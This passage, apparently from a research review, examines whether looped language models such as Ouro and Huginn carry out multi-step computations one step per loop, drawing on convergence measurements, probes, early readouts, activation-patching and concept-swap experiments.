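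Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied a different design, with several separate looped blocks of one or two layers each. Looping within a block changed the state slightly, and moving from one block to the next changed it more. As training progressed, the changes made by successive loops became smaller and closer to perpendicular to each other, so the loops were not just pushing the state further in one direction. Refinement would produce roughly this pattern, but a small update can also carry an exact intermediate result, because replacing node 3 with node 7 in part of a hidden state need not move the whole state very far.

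### Whether Ouro settles

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* that the states of looped language models tend to approach fixed points. They treat Ouro as an exception, which agrees with the finding that Ouro's states keep drifting.

Blayney and colleagues directly measured the states of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, running it for far more than the four loops used in training. Huang and colleagues measured convergence only in their own Huginn-style models. For Ouro, they cite an experiment from *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), by Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis. A looped model normally stores a separate set of information in each loop for later tokens to attend to. If the states have settled, the last loop's set should be able to replace the others. In the experiment, using only the last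 set barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's accuracy collapsed.

This shows that the information from Ouro's four loops is not interchangeable. It doesn't show that Ouro would never converge, because a model could fail the test after four loops and still converge by the fiftieth. The 128-loop run is better evidence of whether Ouro converges.

Other measurements can make Ouro appear to converge. Blayney and colleagues found that the change from one loop to the next eventually became small in Ouro too, but small changes can add up. If loop $t$ moves the state by a distance of $1/t$, always in the same direction, the state never converges, even though the changes shrink toward zero. It would converge if each loop moved it half as far as the loop before.

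| Distance moved | $1/t$ in loop $t$ | Half as much each loop |
|---|---|---|
| In loop 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In loop 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| In loop 128 | 0.008 | almost 0 |
| In loops 5 to 128 combined | 3.35 | 0.125 |

The changes shrink towards zero in both cases, but only the second state approaches a fixed point. The first would move any distance, given enough loops.

The range of loops measured also matters. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that in six-loop runs, Ouro's successive steps became shorter and more alike only up to loop 4. Measurements that stopped there might suggest that the model was converging.

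Ouro's predictions also stabilise sooner than its states. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, early readouts on ordinary text mostly agreed with the final prediction by loop 3. For a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranked first after loop 1. The paper also cites the exit gate as support, but this evidence is weak because the gate was most likely to stop at loop 4. Its average probabilities of stopping at the four loops were 3, 14, 34 and 49 per cent.

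Ouro's architecture may explain why it drifts. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, Blayney and colleagues found that no tested arrangement of normalisation layers was stable without input injection, and Ouro has none. With Ouro's own arrangement, even adding injection did not make the state settle. (Training matters too, as Huang and colleagues found in models that differed only in how far back through the loops the gradient reached.)

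A controlled experiment links this drift to what the layers do. Blayney and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, and fixed the factor $\rho$ by which the old state is multiplied before each new loop adds to it. With $\rho = 0.25$, the mixing profile and the prediction error stayed nearly constant up to 128 loops. With $\rho = 1$, both drifted once the model went beyond its trained range. Ouro's mixing profile also changed when the model ran for many more than four loops, so the model repeats its stages in the loops it was trained to use, but not indefinitely.

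### The loops before a model settles

For the models that converge, many of these findings describe loops that come after the state has settled. The distances to loop 128 identify an endpoint, and orbits and sliders are long-run behaviours. Once a state has settled, successive loops look alike whatever the earlier ones did, as Zhang and colleagues showed for small looped transformers that saturate. Ouro is different because all four of its normal loops run before its state settles.

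Huginn's early loops are clearly useful. Blayney and colleagues trained a separate probe after each layer evaluation to pick the right answer to ARC-Easy questions. Probe accuracy rose substantially over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. This fits refinement, but the probes were trained to predict only the final answer, so a series of intermediate results could have produced the same curve.

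Huang and colleagues measured when individual tokens settle in a Huginn-style model with 100 million parameters. They counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2 per cent in every remaining loop, up to loop 32. Tokens settled at different loops, but the correlation between a token's position and the loop at which it settled was only 0.14. A frontier moving from left to right, like the one in the shuffle models, would have given a correlation close to 1. However, ordinary text rarely contains problems that must be solved from left to right, so the absence of a frontier is weak evidence about how the model would handle such a problem.

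*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looks for intermediate results directly. Lu, Yang and colleagues gave Huginn short arithmetic questions, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and told it to answer without writing out any reasoning. With 16 loops, the model answered only 19 per cent of 2,000 questions correctly. For the main analysis, the team kept 67 questions that the model answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits.

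They used early readout to track how highly the model ranked each digit. If Huginn worked through 2 × 3 + 1 in steps across its loops, the 6 should rise in the ranking before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops, and the answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. Around loop 6, the two changed places on most questions. The team suggests the model might be re-evaluating its answer based on the intermediate result, but did not investigate this further.

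The rise of the intermediate digit is hard to interpret because the team compared it with the word "the", and a model predicting a number should rank every digit above "the". An unrelated digit would have been a better control.

The results also depended heavily on the layer. After the last layer of the block, ordinary early readout gave unrelated words such as "friendships", but passing the same state through Huginn's coda first gave digits. After the first layer, the ordinary readout worked better. The team therefore used each method at the layer where it gave sensible results. An intermediate result could still be present in a form that neither method decodes.

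Even a perfect readout might not have found the expected order, because Huginn could perform both operations in one loop or do part of the computation in its prelude. The experiment is fairly good evidence against a readable sequence of one operation per loop on these questions. It is much weaker evidence against intermediate results in general, especially since early readout had missed most of the entities that probes and patches found in the models trained on stored facts.

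Lu and colleagues also varied the number of loops on GSM8K, again without written reasoning.

| Loops | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.11% | 4.47% | 4.78% | 4.93% | 4.70% | 4.93% | 4.62% |

Going from 4 to 32 loops raised accuracy by less than two percentage points (about 24 of the 1,319 test questions), and 8 loops were enough for most of that gain. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, with 64 loops per token, it scored 24.87 per cent under strict rules for extracting the answer and 38.13 per cent under more flexible ones.

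Hardly any more of these problems became solvable between 8 and 32 loops, though more should have if each additional loop completed another step of a solution. The comparison with written reasoning is less direct, because a 100-token solution with 64 loops per token uses 6,400 loops. Writing also turns each intermediate result into a token that the model can read when it produces the next one.

Lu and colleagues caution that Huginn's loops may still contain a chain of thought too subtle or too widely distributed for their methods to detect. They recommend activation patching as a next step, and other researchers have since used interventions of this kind on Ouro.

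## Interventions on language models solving multi-step problems in words

One experiment in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* puts the cycle task from the small-model experiments into English, with ten people passing a letter round a circle. The prompt contains ten shuffled sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob". It then names the person who starts with the letter and asks who has it after a given number of passes.

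### Eight transfers in four loops

The team fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B on requests for one to four transfers, using four loops and scoring only the final answer. The fine-tuning lasted just 200 updates of eight problems each. The resulting model failed all 256 test requests for eight transfers. The team then froze it and, as with the graph models, trained a linear map to adjust the hidden state. They applied the map before loops 2, 3 and 4 and trained it on requests for one to eight transfers. With the map, the model answered 251 of the 256 test requests correctly.

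To find out what the map changes, the team copied attention patterns from steered runs into unsteered ones. The main patch covered sixteen heads in the last seven layers of the block, in loop 4 only.

| What the unsteered run received in loop 4 | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Steered patterns at the sixteen heads | 248 |
| Steered patterns at sixteen other heads in the same layers | 0 |
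| Steered values only | 0 |
| Patterns from loop 2 | 0 |
| Patterns from an unrelated circle | 0 |

The patterns come from a run in which the model had already computed most of the walk, so they may simply point to the sentence that contains the answer. The 248 correct answers therefore don't mean that the patterns carried out eight transfers in loop 4.

A second test repeats the pattern and output patches from the graph models and supports this reading. In the first run, seven transfers lead to C, who passes the letter to D. In the receiving run, C passes it to E. Patching in the first run's patterns gave E in 182 of 256 cases and D in none, while patching in its heads' outputs gave D in 240. The patterns therefore seem to select C's sentence here too, but the test covers only the last transfer.

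The paper's appendices do not give the number of transfers per loop. Completing eight transfers in four loops does not prove that the model makes at least two per loop, because it could instead go two places backwards round the circle. Sesodia and colleagues checked for this shortcut in one of their cycle models, but this paper includes no such check.

Because Ouro was fine-tuned on the task and the map was trained on requests for eight transfers, the experiment shows only what Ouro's weights can do after this preparation. The original released model might solve such problems differently or not at all. The results also come from one fine-tuned model and one map, and the team could not confirm that the test circles were absent from the fine-tuning data.

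### Deletions and doublings

The same team did look at progress from loop to loop on another task. The prompt is a list of words, and each step deletes the leftmost pair of neighbouring antonyms. In "hot near far cold open closed", the first step deletes "near far". This brings "hot" and "cold" together, so the second step deletes them. The lists in the experiment had 24 words.

The team fine-tuned two copies of Ouro on the first four deletions. One copy had to name the current pair after every loop, and early readout showed one deletion per loop. The other had to name the pair for a requested deletion, and training scored only its answer after loop 4. By loop 3, this copy was right on 255 of 256 requests, including 63 of 64 for the fourth deletion, so it did not need one loop per deletion. It might make several deletions in a loop, or match all the antonyms at once, like brackets, and then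 work out their order.

The team then trained a map for each copy on up to eight deletions. On deletions five to eight, the copy trained only on final answers got 251 of 256 right, and the copy trained on every step got 20. Training on every step seems to have produced an operation that is hard to speed up, as it did in the graph models.

The paper also describes a looped version of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model with 36 layers. The team looped the whole stack, trained it with four loops on tasks of one to four steps, then froze the model and trained a map for runs of eight loops. One task was to double a number repeatedly. When asked for five to eight doublings, the model was right 3 per cent of the time if stopped after loop 4. Running four more loops raised this to 100 per cent with the map and 4 per cent without it.

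On problems requiring one to four steps, across all five tasks, accuracy was 100 per cent after loop 4 and 99.4 per cent after loop 8. The later loops are therefore needed for long problems but rarely change answers that are already finished. A block that doubled the number in every loop would overshoot on short problems. The team scored only complete answers, so we don't know what number the model holds halfway through a long problem.

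### Which box to open

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested the released Ouro models without fine-tuning. Their prompts describe four people, four boxes and four colours in sentences such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then ask what colour is in Bob's box. To answer, the model has to find the box and then its colour.

Ouro could do either lookup alone almost perfectly after one loop. On the combined question, choosing among the four colours, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 58 per cent of the time after loop 1 and 94 per cent after loop 3. The larger model improved from 65 to over 99 per cent. So later loops help mainly with combining the facts. But accuracy after loop 1 was already well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, so the models often did both lookups in a single loop.

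In attention, a position's query helps determine which positions it takes information from. Because every loop uses the same weights, Mu and Wang could replace the queries in loop 1 with those from loop 3 at the same layers and heads. They did this only at the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Among questions the model answered incorrectly after loop 1 but correctly after loop 3, the replacement corrected 90 per cent in the smaller model and 97 per cent in the larger. Queries from a different question corrected 24 and 21 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

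The late queries could carry either the box or the finished answer. To find out which, Mu and Wang used pairs of prompts in which Bob has different boxes. Suppose Bob has box D in the donor prompt and box A in the receiving prompt, and box D contains blue in the donor prompt but red in the receiving prompt. The model should then answer red if the queries from the donor prompt carry the box, and blue if they carry the answer.

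| Colour the model chose after loop 1 | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving prompt's colour for the donor's box | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Donor's answer | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| Colour in the line where the donor's answer stood | 26.2% | 34.8% |
| Receiving prompt's own answer | 15.5% | 9.0% |

The model most often looked up the donor's box among the receiving prompt's facts. This is the best evidence so far that a released looped language model uses an intermediate result in the way a stepwise account predicts. The evidence is incomplete, because this lookup explains fewer than half the answers, and the larger model often used a line's position instead.

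Mu and Wang also ran the reverse intervention, holding the queries at their loop-1 values throughout loops 2 to 4. This removed the entire gain from looping, which also supports a role for the queries. Their control question, "What color is in box D which Bob has?", has the same answer and length as the original but names the box. In the larger model, freezing the queries lowered performance by 35 percentage points on the original question and 5 on the control. In the smaller model, the drops were 38 and 21 points, so the queries also matter for simple lookups in that model.

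These results don't show that the first lookup happens in loop 1 and the second in a later loop. The transplant supplies new queries at every layer, and Mu and Wang do not claim to know where the model identifies the box. The larger model had also almost finished by loop 2, since loop 3 corrected its answers to only 12 of 600 questions.

The effect was much weaker on questions drawn from Wikipedia passages. In the larger model, late queries corrected 34 per cent of the relevant errors, compared with 19 per cent for queries from another question. In the smaller model, the figures were 7 and 6 per cent. When Mu and Wang repeated the crossed test with the larger model, it followed the donor's intermediate fact in 27.7 per cent of cases, and in 26.2 per cent when the queries were unrelated.

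### Changing a concept in one loop or in several

These prompts supplied all the facts the model needed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tests Ouro-2.6B on questions that require it to recall facts from its weights. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model could first recall France. If it does, replacing France with Italy inside the model should change the answer from Paris to Rome.

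To make such a change, Wang and Reid need to know which direction in the hidden state represents a concept. They calculate the average Jacobian from a layer $v$ to a later layer $t$, over 1,000 passages of text, and use it to trace a word's output vector $u$ back to the earlier layer:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad d = \frac{J_v^{\top}u}{\lVert J_v^{\top}u\rVert}.$$

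Moving the state along $d$ should make the word more likely. A swap transfers the state's component along one concept's direction to another concept's direction. Wang and Reid made swaps at every token position and throughout a band of middle layers, either in one loop or in loops 2, 3 and 4 together. They ran 48 trials in each category and counted how often the answer changed to the one the new concept implies.

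| Loops with the swap | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers | Total out of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 (25%) |

A swap in loop 3 alone succeeded in 29 per cent of trials. Swaps in one loop can fail for two reasons. First, later loops can undo the change. In the failed loop-2 trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 among all possible tokens by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by loop 4 while the original answer returned to first place. Second, in loop 4, the last loop, the original answer is already in first place and the swap is often too weak to displace it. Holding the change through all three loops keeps the original answer from recovering.

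Even swapping in all three loops failed more often than it succeeded, and results differed greatly between categories. For countries, swapping in loop 2 alone worked almost as well as swapping in all three, so later loops hardly undid the swap. The evidence that later loops undo a swap comes from months and animals.

*Loop as a Bridge* (2026) reports a similar pattern when Ouro has to identify a concept that researchers have added to its hidden state. Extra loops improved its accuracy only when the researchers added the concept in the last loop.

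### Repeating the work or taking the next step

Suppose that Ouro retrieves France from a mention of the Eiffel Tower in loop 2 and uses it to find Paris in loop 3. Replacing France with Italy in loop 2 should then make loop 3 produce Rome, since loop 3 doesn't need to use the Eiffel Tower again. When the answer returns to Paris, later loops must have repeated some earlier work or used another copy of the concept of France.

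Wang and Reid favour the first explanation, that each loop derives the content again from the context. They also removed a concept's direction in loop 2 without replacing it, and all 42 correct answers stayed correct. Removing it in loops 2 to 4 left 30 correct. But removing the ten directions that best accounted for the state in loop 2 left only 6 correct, while removing ten random directions in all three loops left 37. Later loops can therefore make up for the loss of one concept, but they depend heavily on what loop 2 passes on and don't start again from the prompt alone.

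A loop that repeats earlier work can also take the next step, as the self-repairing $A_5$ model of Zhang and colleagues showed. Later loops add steps if they also produce results that earlier ones could not. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens found only words such as "footwear" in loop 1, then Italy in loop 2, so loop 2 appears to add a step. But in the swap experiments the original answer usually ranked first by the end of loop 2, which left loops 3 and 4 little to do except maintain it. Questions with more hops would better test whether loops 3 and 4 can do more.

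The evidence for repetition is clearer in Huginn. Huginn receives the input again in every loop, so Wang and Reid could change the question partway through a 16-loop run. They used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and switched the input at various points, as late as loop 12. In all 30 cases the model gave the new question's answer, which ranked near first within about four loops of the switch. When they cut off the input from loop 8, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop.

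Huginn thus needs only a few loops for these questions and uses the rest to recalculate an answer it already has. It recovers in a similar way to Bansal and colleagues' maze networks. Neither result shows whether each of the few loops that find the answer performs a separate step.

Swapping intermediate concepts worked less well in Huginn than in Ouro. On a set of two-hop questions, it succeeded in 5 of 90 trials in Huginn, compared with 26 in Ouro. Huginn answered only 25 of the 90 correctly without intervention, so it may have had few intermediate results to change.

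### Unwritten sums in word problems

Arithmetic problems are useful because researchers can calculate the intermediate values. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) gave Ouro-1.4B problems such as one in which Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13. The answer is 47, and the model never writes the intermediate sum, 60.

A probe that successfully predicts the 60 may only be detecting the two 30s. Shalev Merin therefore compared the probe's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from copies of the separate numbers alone. Just before the last digit of the answer, the probe identified the sum's last digit more accurately than those copies would allow. Changing "gave" to "took" in the first step also shifted what the state represented from the sum towards the difference. However, the sum and difference explained less than 1 per cent of the variance that remained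 after removing the copies and the answer.

Even this doesn't prove that Ouro calculated the sum first. The number 60 ends in 0, but so does 7 + 3, where 7 is the last digit of the answer and 3 is the last digit of the number subtracted. The model could have found the answer another way and produced the 0 as a by-product.

To test whether the model uses the sum, Shalev Merin replaced the part of the state that represents it with the corresponding part from another problem, at the ends of loops 1 to 3. The written digit changed to the other problem's in about 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random replacement and 91 per cent for replacing the part that represents the answer. The sum may have a weak effect, but Shalev Merin considers the question unresolved. The test covered only one position, so it would miss a sum that the model keeps elsewhere.

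Here too, Ouro's accuracy does not suggest that each loop performs one operation. When the model had to answer GSM8K questions directly, its accuracy rose from 6.5 per cent after one loop to 23 per cent after four, but almost all the gain came in the second loop.

### How the small-model tests differ

Liang and colleagues knew which entity their matched model should hold after each loop, so they could predict the effect of replacing it. In the experiments on released language models, researchers didn't know what the model should hold after each loop. Mu and Wang knew which box the model needed, but not in which loop it should find it. Wang and Reid chose their loops without knowing when the model would need each concept. The transfer and deletion tasks have a known result for every step, but they require fine-tuned models.

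The language experiments have strong controls. One is Mu and Wang's question that names the box. Another is the test in the letter task where patterns from loop 2 failed in loop 4. This second control shows that the effect depends on which loop the patterns come from, but it does not show that each loop performs the next transfer.

Their modest success rates are also hard to interpret, because patches can fail even in models that clearly work in steps. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) examines ten small looped models that solve exactly one position per loop, without errors, over 32 positions. It replaced the state at position 8 in loop 8 with the state from a run that had reached a different result, then checked whether all the later outputs changed as they would under the algorithm. When the outputs were read after loop 32, this happened for none of 237 pairs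 of runs in seven of the models and for one pair in each of the other three.

This score is very strict because one wrong output counts as a failure and the model must also keep its earlier results until loop 32. But a donor state with the same result and a different history could also disrupt the run that received it, whereas replacing a state with itself changed nothing. A hidden state evidently contains more than the current result, and some of that content may not fit the new run. Mu and Wang's 45 to 48 per cent could therefore understate how often Ouro uses the box.

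## Why step structure may not carry over to natural language

Small looped transformers trained on cycles, shuffles or chains of facts often move through intermediate results at a steady rate. Pretrained language models have shown this only in part. Ouro, for example, sometimes looks up a box as an intermediate step towards finding a colour. Several differences between the two kinds of model could keep steps from forming, or the steps may be there and researchers' tests may have missed them.

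| | Small cycle model | Huginn | Ouro 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the loop | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Loops in training | Always 8 | Random, about 32 on average | Always 4 |
| Effective depth of the loops | 32 | 128 | 96 |
| Loops that receive a gradient | All | Last 8 | All |
| When training scores the output | After the last loop | After the last loop | After every loop |

Huginn's loop has as many layers as the small model's, so loop size can't explain why Huginn shows so little step structure. Ouro, like the small model, has a fixed loop budget, so a random budget can't explain the result for Ouro.

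### Random budgets and truncated gradients

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Huginn's training may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found so little evidence of steps in it. Each cycle model had a single fixed loop budget in training, and the number of hops per loop adapted to that budget. Huginn had no fixed budget, and its early loops usually received no gradient.

Suppose that $J_t$ is the effect of a small change in the state entering loop $t$ on the state leaving it, and that $B_t$ is the direct effect of the weights in loop $t$. The shared weights $\theta$ then affect the final state through every loop:

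$$\frac{dh(T)}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} B_t.$$

Huginn's training keeps only the last eight terms. If all the $B_t$ are treated as equal and every $J_t$ as the same number, the 24 terms missing from a run of 32 loops make up less than half a per cent of the sum when that number is 0.5, about 41 per cent when it is 0.9, and 75 per cent when it is 1. Truncation therefore discards little when the influence of early loops fades, as it does under refinement, but much more when a model has to compute a partial result in loop 3 and preserve it until loop 30.

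Truncation may still do only limited damage to a stepwise method, because all the loops use the same weights. If training through the last eight loops makes the block perform one round of Bellman-Ford, the first 24 loops will perform it too. Truncation does discourage a schedule in which early loops do special work for later ones.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of truncation on ordinary text. They trained 100-million-parameter models with exactly five loops and varied how far back the gradient reached, choosing a suitable learning rate for each version. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. The last column shows how much perplexity rose when later tokens could attend only to what earlier tokens had stored in their last loop.

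| Loops that receive a gradient | Perplexity with 5 loops | Perplexity with 64 loops | Rise with last-loop states only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 22% |
| Last 2 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 3% |

The model trained with the full gradient performed best at five loops. Training with the truncated gradient only requires the last two loops to turn whatever state they receive into a good prediction. Huang and colleagues argue that this favours states that further loops leave unchanged. The truncated model was also worse than the full-gradient model at five loops, which suggests that having different loops do different work has some value on text.

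This effect can occur without truncation. In training with the full gradient and a random number of loops averaging five, perplexity was slightly lower at 64 loops than at 5. At 400 million parameters, truncating the gradient to the last four or more loops changed perplexity by less than 1 per cent. Truncation and the random number of loops in Huginn's training both push a model towards fixed points, but the random number of loops seems to be enough by itself.

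The same team trained models with 1.6 billion parameters and compared their accuracy on GSM8K when later tokens could use the separate states that each loop normally stores, and when they could use only the states from the last loop.

| Loops in training | Separate states for each loop | Last-loop states only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Random, with Huginn's type of distribution and a mean of 5 | 44.1% | 47.6% |
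| Random, with a learned distribution and a mean of about 5 | 50.3% | 47.9% |

The model that always ran five loops clearly stored different information in different loops, and it needed that information to solve the problems. We would expect this whether its loops computed successive results or performed different stages of ordinary text processing. Huang and colleagues did not look for the steps of an algorithm, and they trained one model per setting.

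The models with random budgets didn't need the separate states, but this doesn't rule out steps either, because the replacement affects only the information available from earlier tokens. A model could work strictly in steps and still pass the test by keeping a running result at its current position and updating it in each loop.

A model trained with random loop budgets can still learn steps. Liang and colleagues' sampled model ran between two and eight loops in training, and its frontier advanced by one or two positions per loop. The best counterexample for truncation is Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss, which also cuts the gradient to early loops. Their convolutional networks still solved strings far longer than those in training, although this is weaker evidence about attention because convolution forces information to travel gradually. Training method probably affects how soon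 a model settles and whether its loops are interchangeable, but it does not seem to be enough to remove step structure from a task that has it.

### Dozens of layers in each loop

Ouro's smaller model is three times as deep overall as the cycle model, with 96 layer evaluations (24 layers looped 4 times) against 32 (4 layers looped 8 times), but it has six times as many layers in each loop.

Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer climbed up to one link per layer after the first. At that rate, Ouro's 24 layers could climb 23 links in one loop. Few questions in ordinary text need that many lookups, so Ouro could complete an entire chain before the first loop ends. Its steps would then correspond to layers inside the loop rather than to loops.

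*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* separates the number of loops from the effective depth in an experiment on simplified school mathematics problems. The problems are written as equations between named quantities. Some quantities depend on others, through at most four levels, and all arithmetic is modulo 7. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of layers and loops. The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage. Random guessing would score about 14%.

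| Effective depth | 1-layer block | 2-layer block | 4-layer block | Untied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 52.3 | 54.0 | – | – |
| 4 | 69.9 | 66.9 | 71.3 | – |
| 8 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 73.2 |

Each row contains models with different numbers of loops and nearly the same accuracy. At an effective depth of four, the model with a one-layer block runs four loops, while the model with a four-layer block runs only once. The task evidently needs a certain number of layers, and how they are divided into loops matters little. The other columns therefore give reason to doubt that each loop handles one level of dependencies, although the first column alone fits that pattern, with most of the gain coming by the fourth loop. However, the experiment measured only accuracy, and models with equal scores may have used different methods.

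Results from Ouro fit this explanation fairly well. The released models often answered the questions about boxes and colours after a single loop, and the copy trained to delete antonyms using only final answers did not need one loop per deletion. But later loops helped on the box questions, so one loop is not always enough.

Loops can align with steps even when the loop is large. Another copy of Ouro, trained on the same deletions but scored after every loop, made exactly one deletion per loop. Since the two copies had the same architecture and pretrained weights, the difference must come from how the team trained them on the task. Ouro's original training, by contrast, scored every loop on the finished prediction, which encourages a model to complete as much as it can in loop 1.

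### What next-token prediction rewards

When a model is trained on cycles, every prompt contains the same kind of problem, the training data includes walks of every length, and each hop has exactly one correct result. Sesodia and colleagues point out that ordinary pretraining lacks these conditions, and they don't claim that their models would learn to hop without them.

The problem about Maya's stickers (30 + 30 − 13) can be solved by adding first, which gives 60 and then 47, or by subtracting first, which gives 17 and then 47. Next-token prediction rewards the 47 equally either way. It also scores every other word in the passage, and most of those depend on grammar or familiar phrases. If the text writes out "30 + 30 = 60", the model needs only one operation to predict the 60 and can then read it when predicting the next result. Training on such text puts little pressure on the model to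 do the whole calculation internally, one operation per loop. On compressible tasks, a model may not need every intermediate result, as the experiments with composite moduli showed.

Text models seem to spread their work over the available loops much less than the shuffle models did. Huang and colleagues measured when each token's state settled in two models of 100 million parameters. The median token settled at loop 7 in a model trained with an average of 5 loops, and at loop 11 in one trained with an average of 25. Under the budget law that Zhang and colleagues found for shuffles, five times as many loops should have slowed the computation to about a fifth of its speed. The comparison is rough, because the two models also differed in their training recipes and because a state can keep changing after the answer is final. The median also wouldn't show whether a small number of tokens needed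 many steps.

Ekbote and colleagues also found signs that repeating one operation does not keep improving text prediction. Their models generally predicted better with more loops, up to 16, but each additional loop helped less. At 32 loops, which they tried with models of 70 and 100 million parameters, predictions got worse or training became unstable. Even with small weight corrections for each loop, the looped models predicted text less well than an unlooped model with twice as many distinct layers and similar training computation. On the hop task, by contrast, tying the layers made learning easier at the same effective depth.

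But average prediction error combines several abilities, and looping helps some more than others. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* separated them by training language models on 250 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The baseline had 24 distinct layers and about a billion parameters. The looped models had 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers, repeated to reach an effective depth of 24. Each looped model had a shallow counterpart with the same number of layers but no looping.

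The researchers tested all of them on 19 tasks, which included questions answered from memory, questions about a given passage, and mathematical word problems. One can express the benefit of looping as the share of the gap between the shallow and deep models that it closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{looped score} - \text{shallow score}}{\text{deep score} - \text{shallow score}}.$$

If the three models scored 28, 20 and 30, looping would have closed 80 per cent of the gap. The looped models predicted text and recalled facts less accurately than the deep model. They came much closer on reasoning, and sometimes did better than the deep model despite having a fraction of its parameters.

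Zhu and colleagues found a similar split in controlled experiments for Ouro. Models with and without loops both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so looping did not let them store more facts. But it greatly improved their performance on tasks that require combining facts.

This split supports part of the explanation based on the training objective. Much of next-token prediction is recall, and looping adds little to what a model can store. But the results also show that repeated layers help with some problems found in text. They do not show how the models solve those problems, since combining two facts could take one loop, several loops or a few layers within a loop.

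### Steps that the tests could miss

Lu and colleagues examined Huginn with early readouts and trained no probes. Sesodia and colleagues think this may explain part of the negative result. Early readouts missed many intermediate results that probes found, both in the cycle models and in the models trained on stored facts.

A negative result from such an instrument is therefore only weak evidence that a model does not work in steps. Suppose that early readout detects the steps in one out of five models that work in steps, and never reports steps in a model that has none. Someone who initially puts the chance that Huginn works in steps at 50 per cent should, after a negative result, still put it at 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 44 per cent. The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, as nobody has measured how often early readout succeeds on pretrained models.

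Probes are more sensitive, but they need labels. On a cycle, a researcher knows which node to look for after each hop. In Maya's problem, the right label could be 60 or 17, at any token and after any layer. With 96 layer evaluations, 40 tokens and two candidate labels, there are 7,680 combinations to test. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, the search would produce about 77 false positives even if the model computed no intermediate results. Control tasks and patches can filter these out, but the researcher must also choose where and when to patch.

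Some of the evidence against steps doesn't depend on reading the hidden state. Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K without written reasoning hardly rose after 8 loops, and when Wang and Reid changed a question partway through a run, Huginn needed only about four loops to answer the new one. These findings are fairly strong evidence that Huginn does not spread one long calculation over its normal 32 loops. It might still carry out a short sequence of steps in the first few loops, which early readout could easily miss.

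Detection has been somewhat more successful for Ouro, since Mu and Wang showed by exchanging queries that the model uses an intermediate result at least some of the time. Results have not been matched to loops, however, and doing so would require tests after individual layers as well as at the ends of loops.

Agreement between early and final outputs can't fill this gap. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's latent reasoning traces are better aligned with its final outputs than written chains of thought are, and take this as evidence of faithful reasoning. But successive drafts of the same answer would also agree with the final output, and a real intermediate step often differs from it, as 60 differs from the answer of 47 in Maya's problem.

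### The case for a repeated operation in text

Ordinary text does contain chains of identical lookups. If the key is in the drawer, the drawer is in the desk and the desk is in the study, finding the key's room takes three identical lookups. Computer code has many similar chains, in which one variable takes its value from another. A model that learned a general lookup could use it on all of these chains instead of learning a separate solution for each length.

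The reasoning results in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* are the best evidence that pretraining favours something of this kind. Greater depth alone can't explain them, because the deep model had the same effective depth as the looped ones. Better text prediction can't explain them either, because the looped models were worse at it. That leaves a bias towards solutions that reuse the same computation. The bias doesn't require exact weight tying. When the researchers encouraged the layers of an untied model to resemble each other, its reasoning improved in a similar way and its predictions got no worse.

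The reused computation may be more general than a lookup. Blayney and colleagues found that looped language models tend to repeat whole stages of text processing, which could improve reasoning without each repetition advancing an algorithm by one step. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* reports that accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling of depth adds about the same amount of accuracy. Refinement with diminishing returns could produce that curve, but a stepwise method could too if as many problems needed five to eight steps as needed three or four.

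The fine-tuning experiments on Ouro give the idea some further support. Ouro learned to follow the transfers of a letter after only 200 updates. Learning a lookup from scratch would probably have taken longer, so the pretrained weights may already have contained a similar one.

Huang and colleagues changed the training method on text, where no one knows the correct intermediate states, while Sesodia and colleagues worked with known states but trained their models on a single artificial task. A combined experiment could train the same small looped model on cycles mixed with a growing share of ordinary text, then repeat the runs with random budgets and truncated gradients, using probes to follow the hops in every version. If the hops stopped lining up with the loops as the share of text grew, the training data would be responsible. If this happened only with random budgets or truncated gradients,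 the cause would be the training method.
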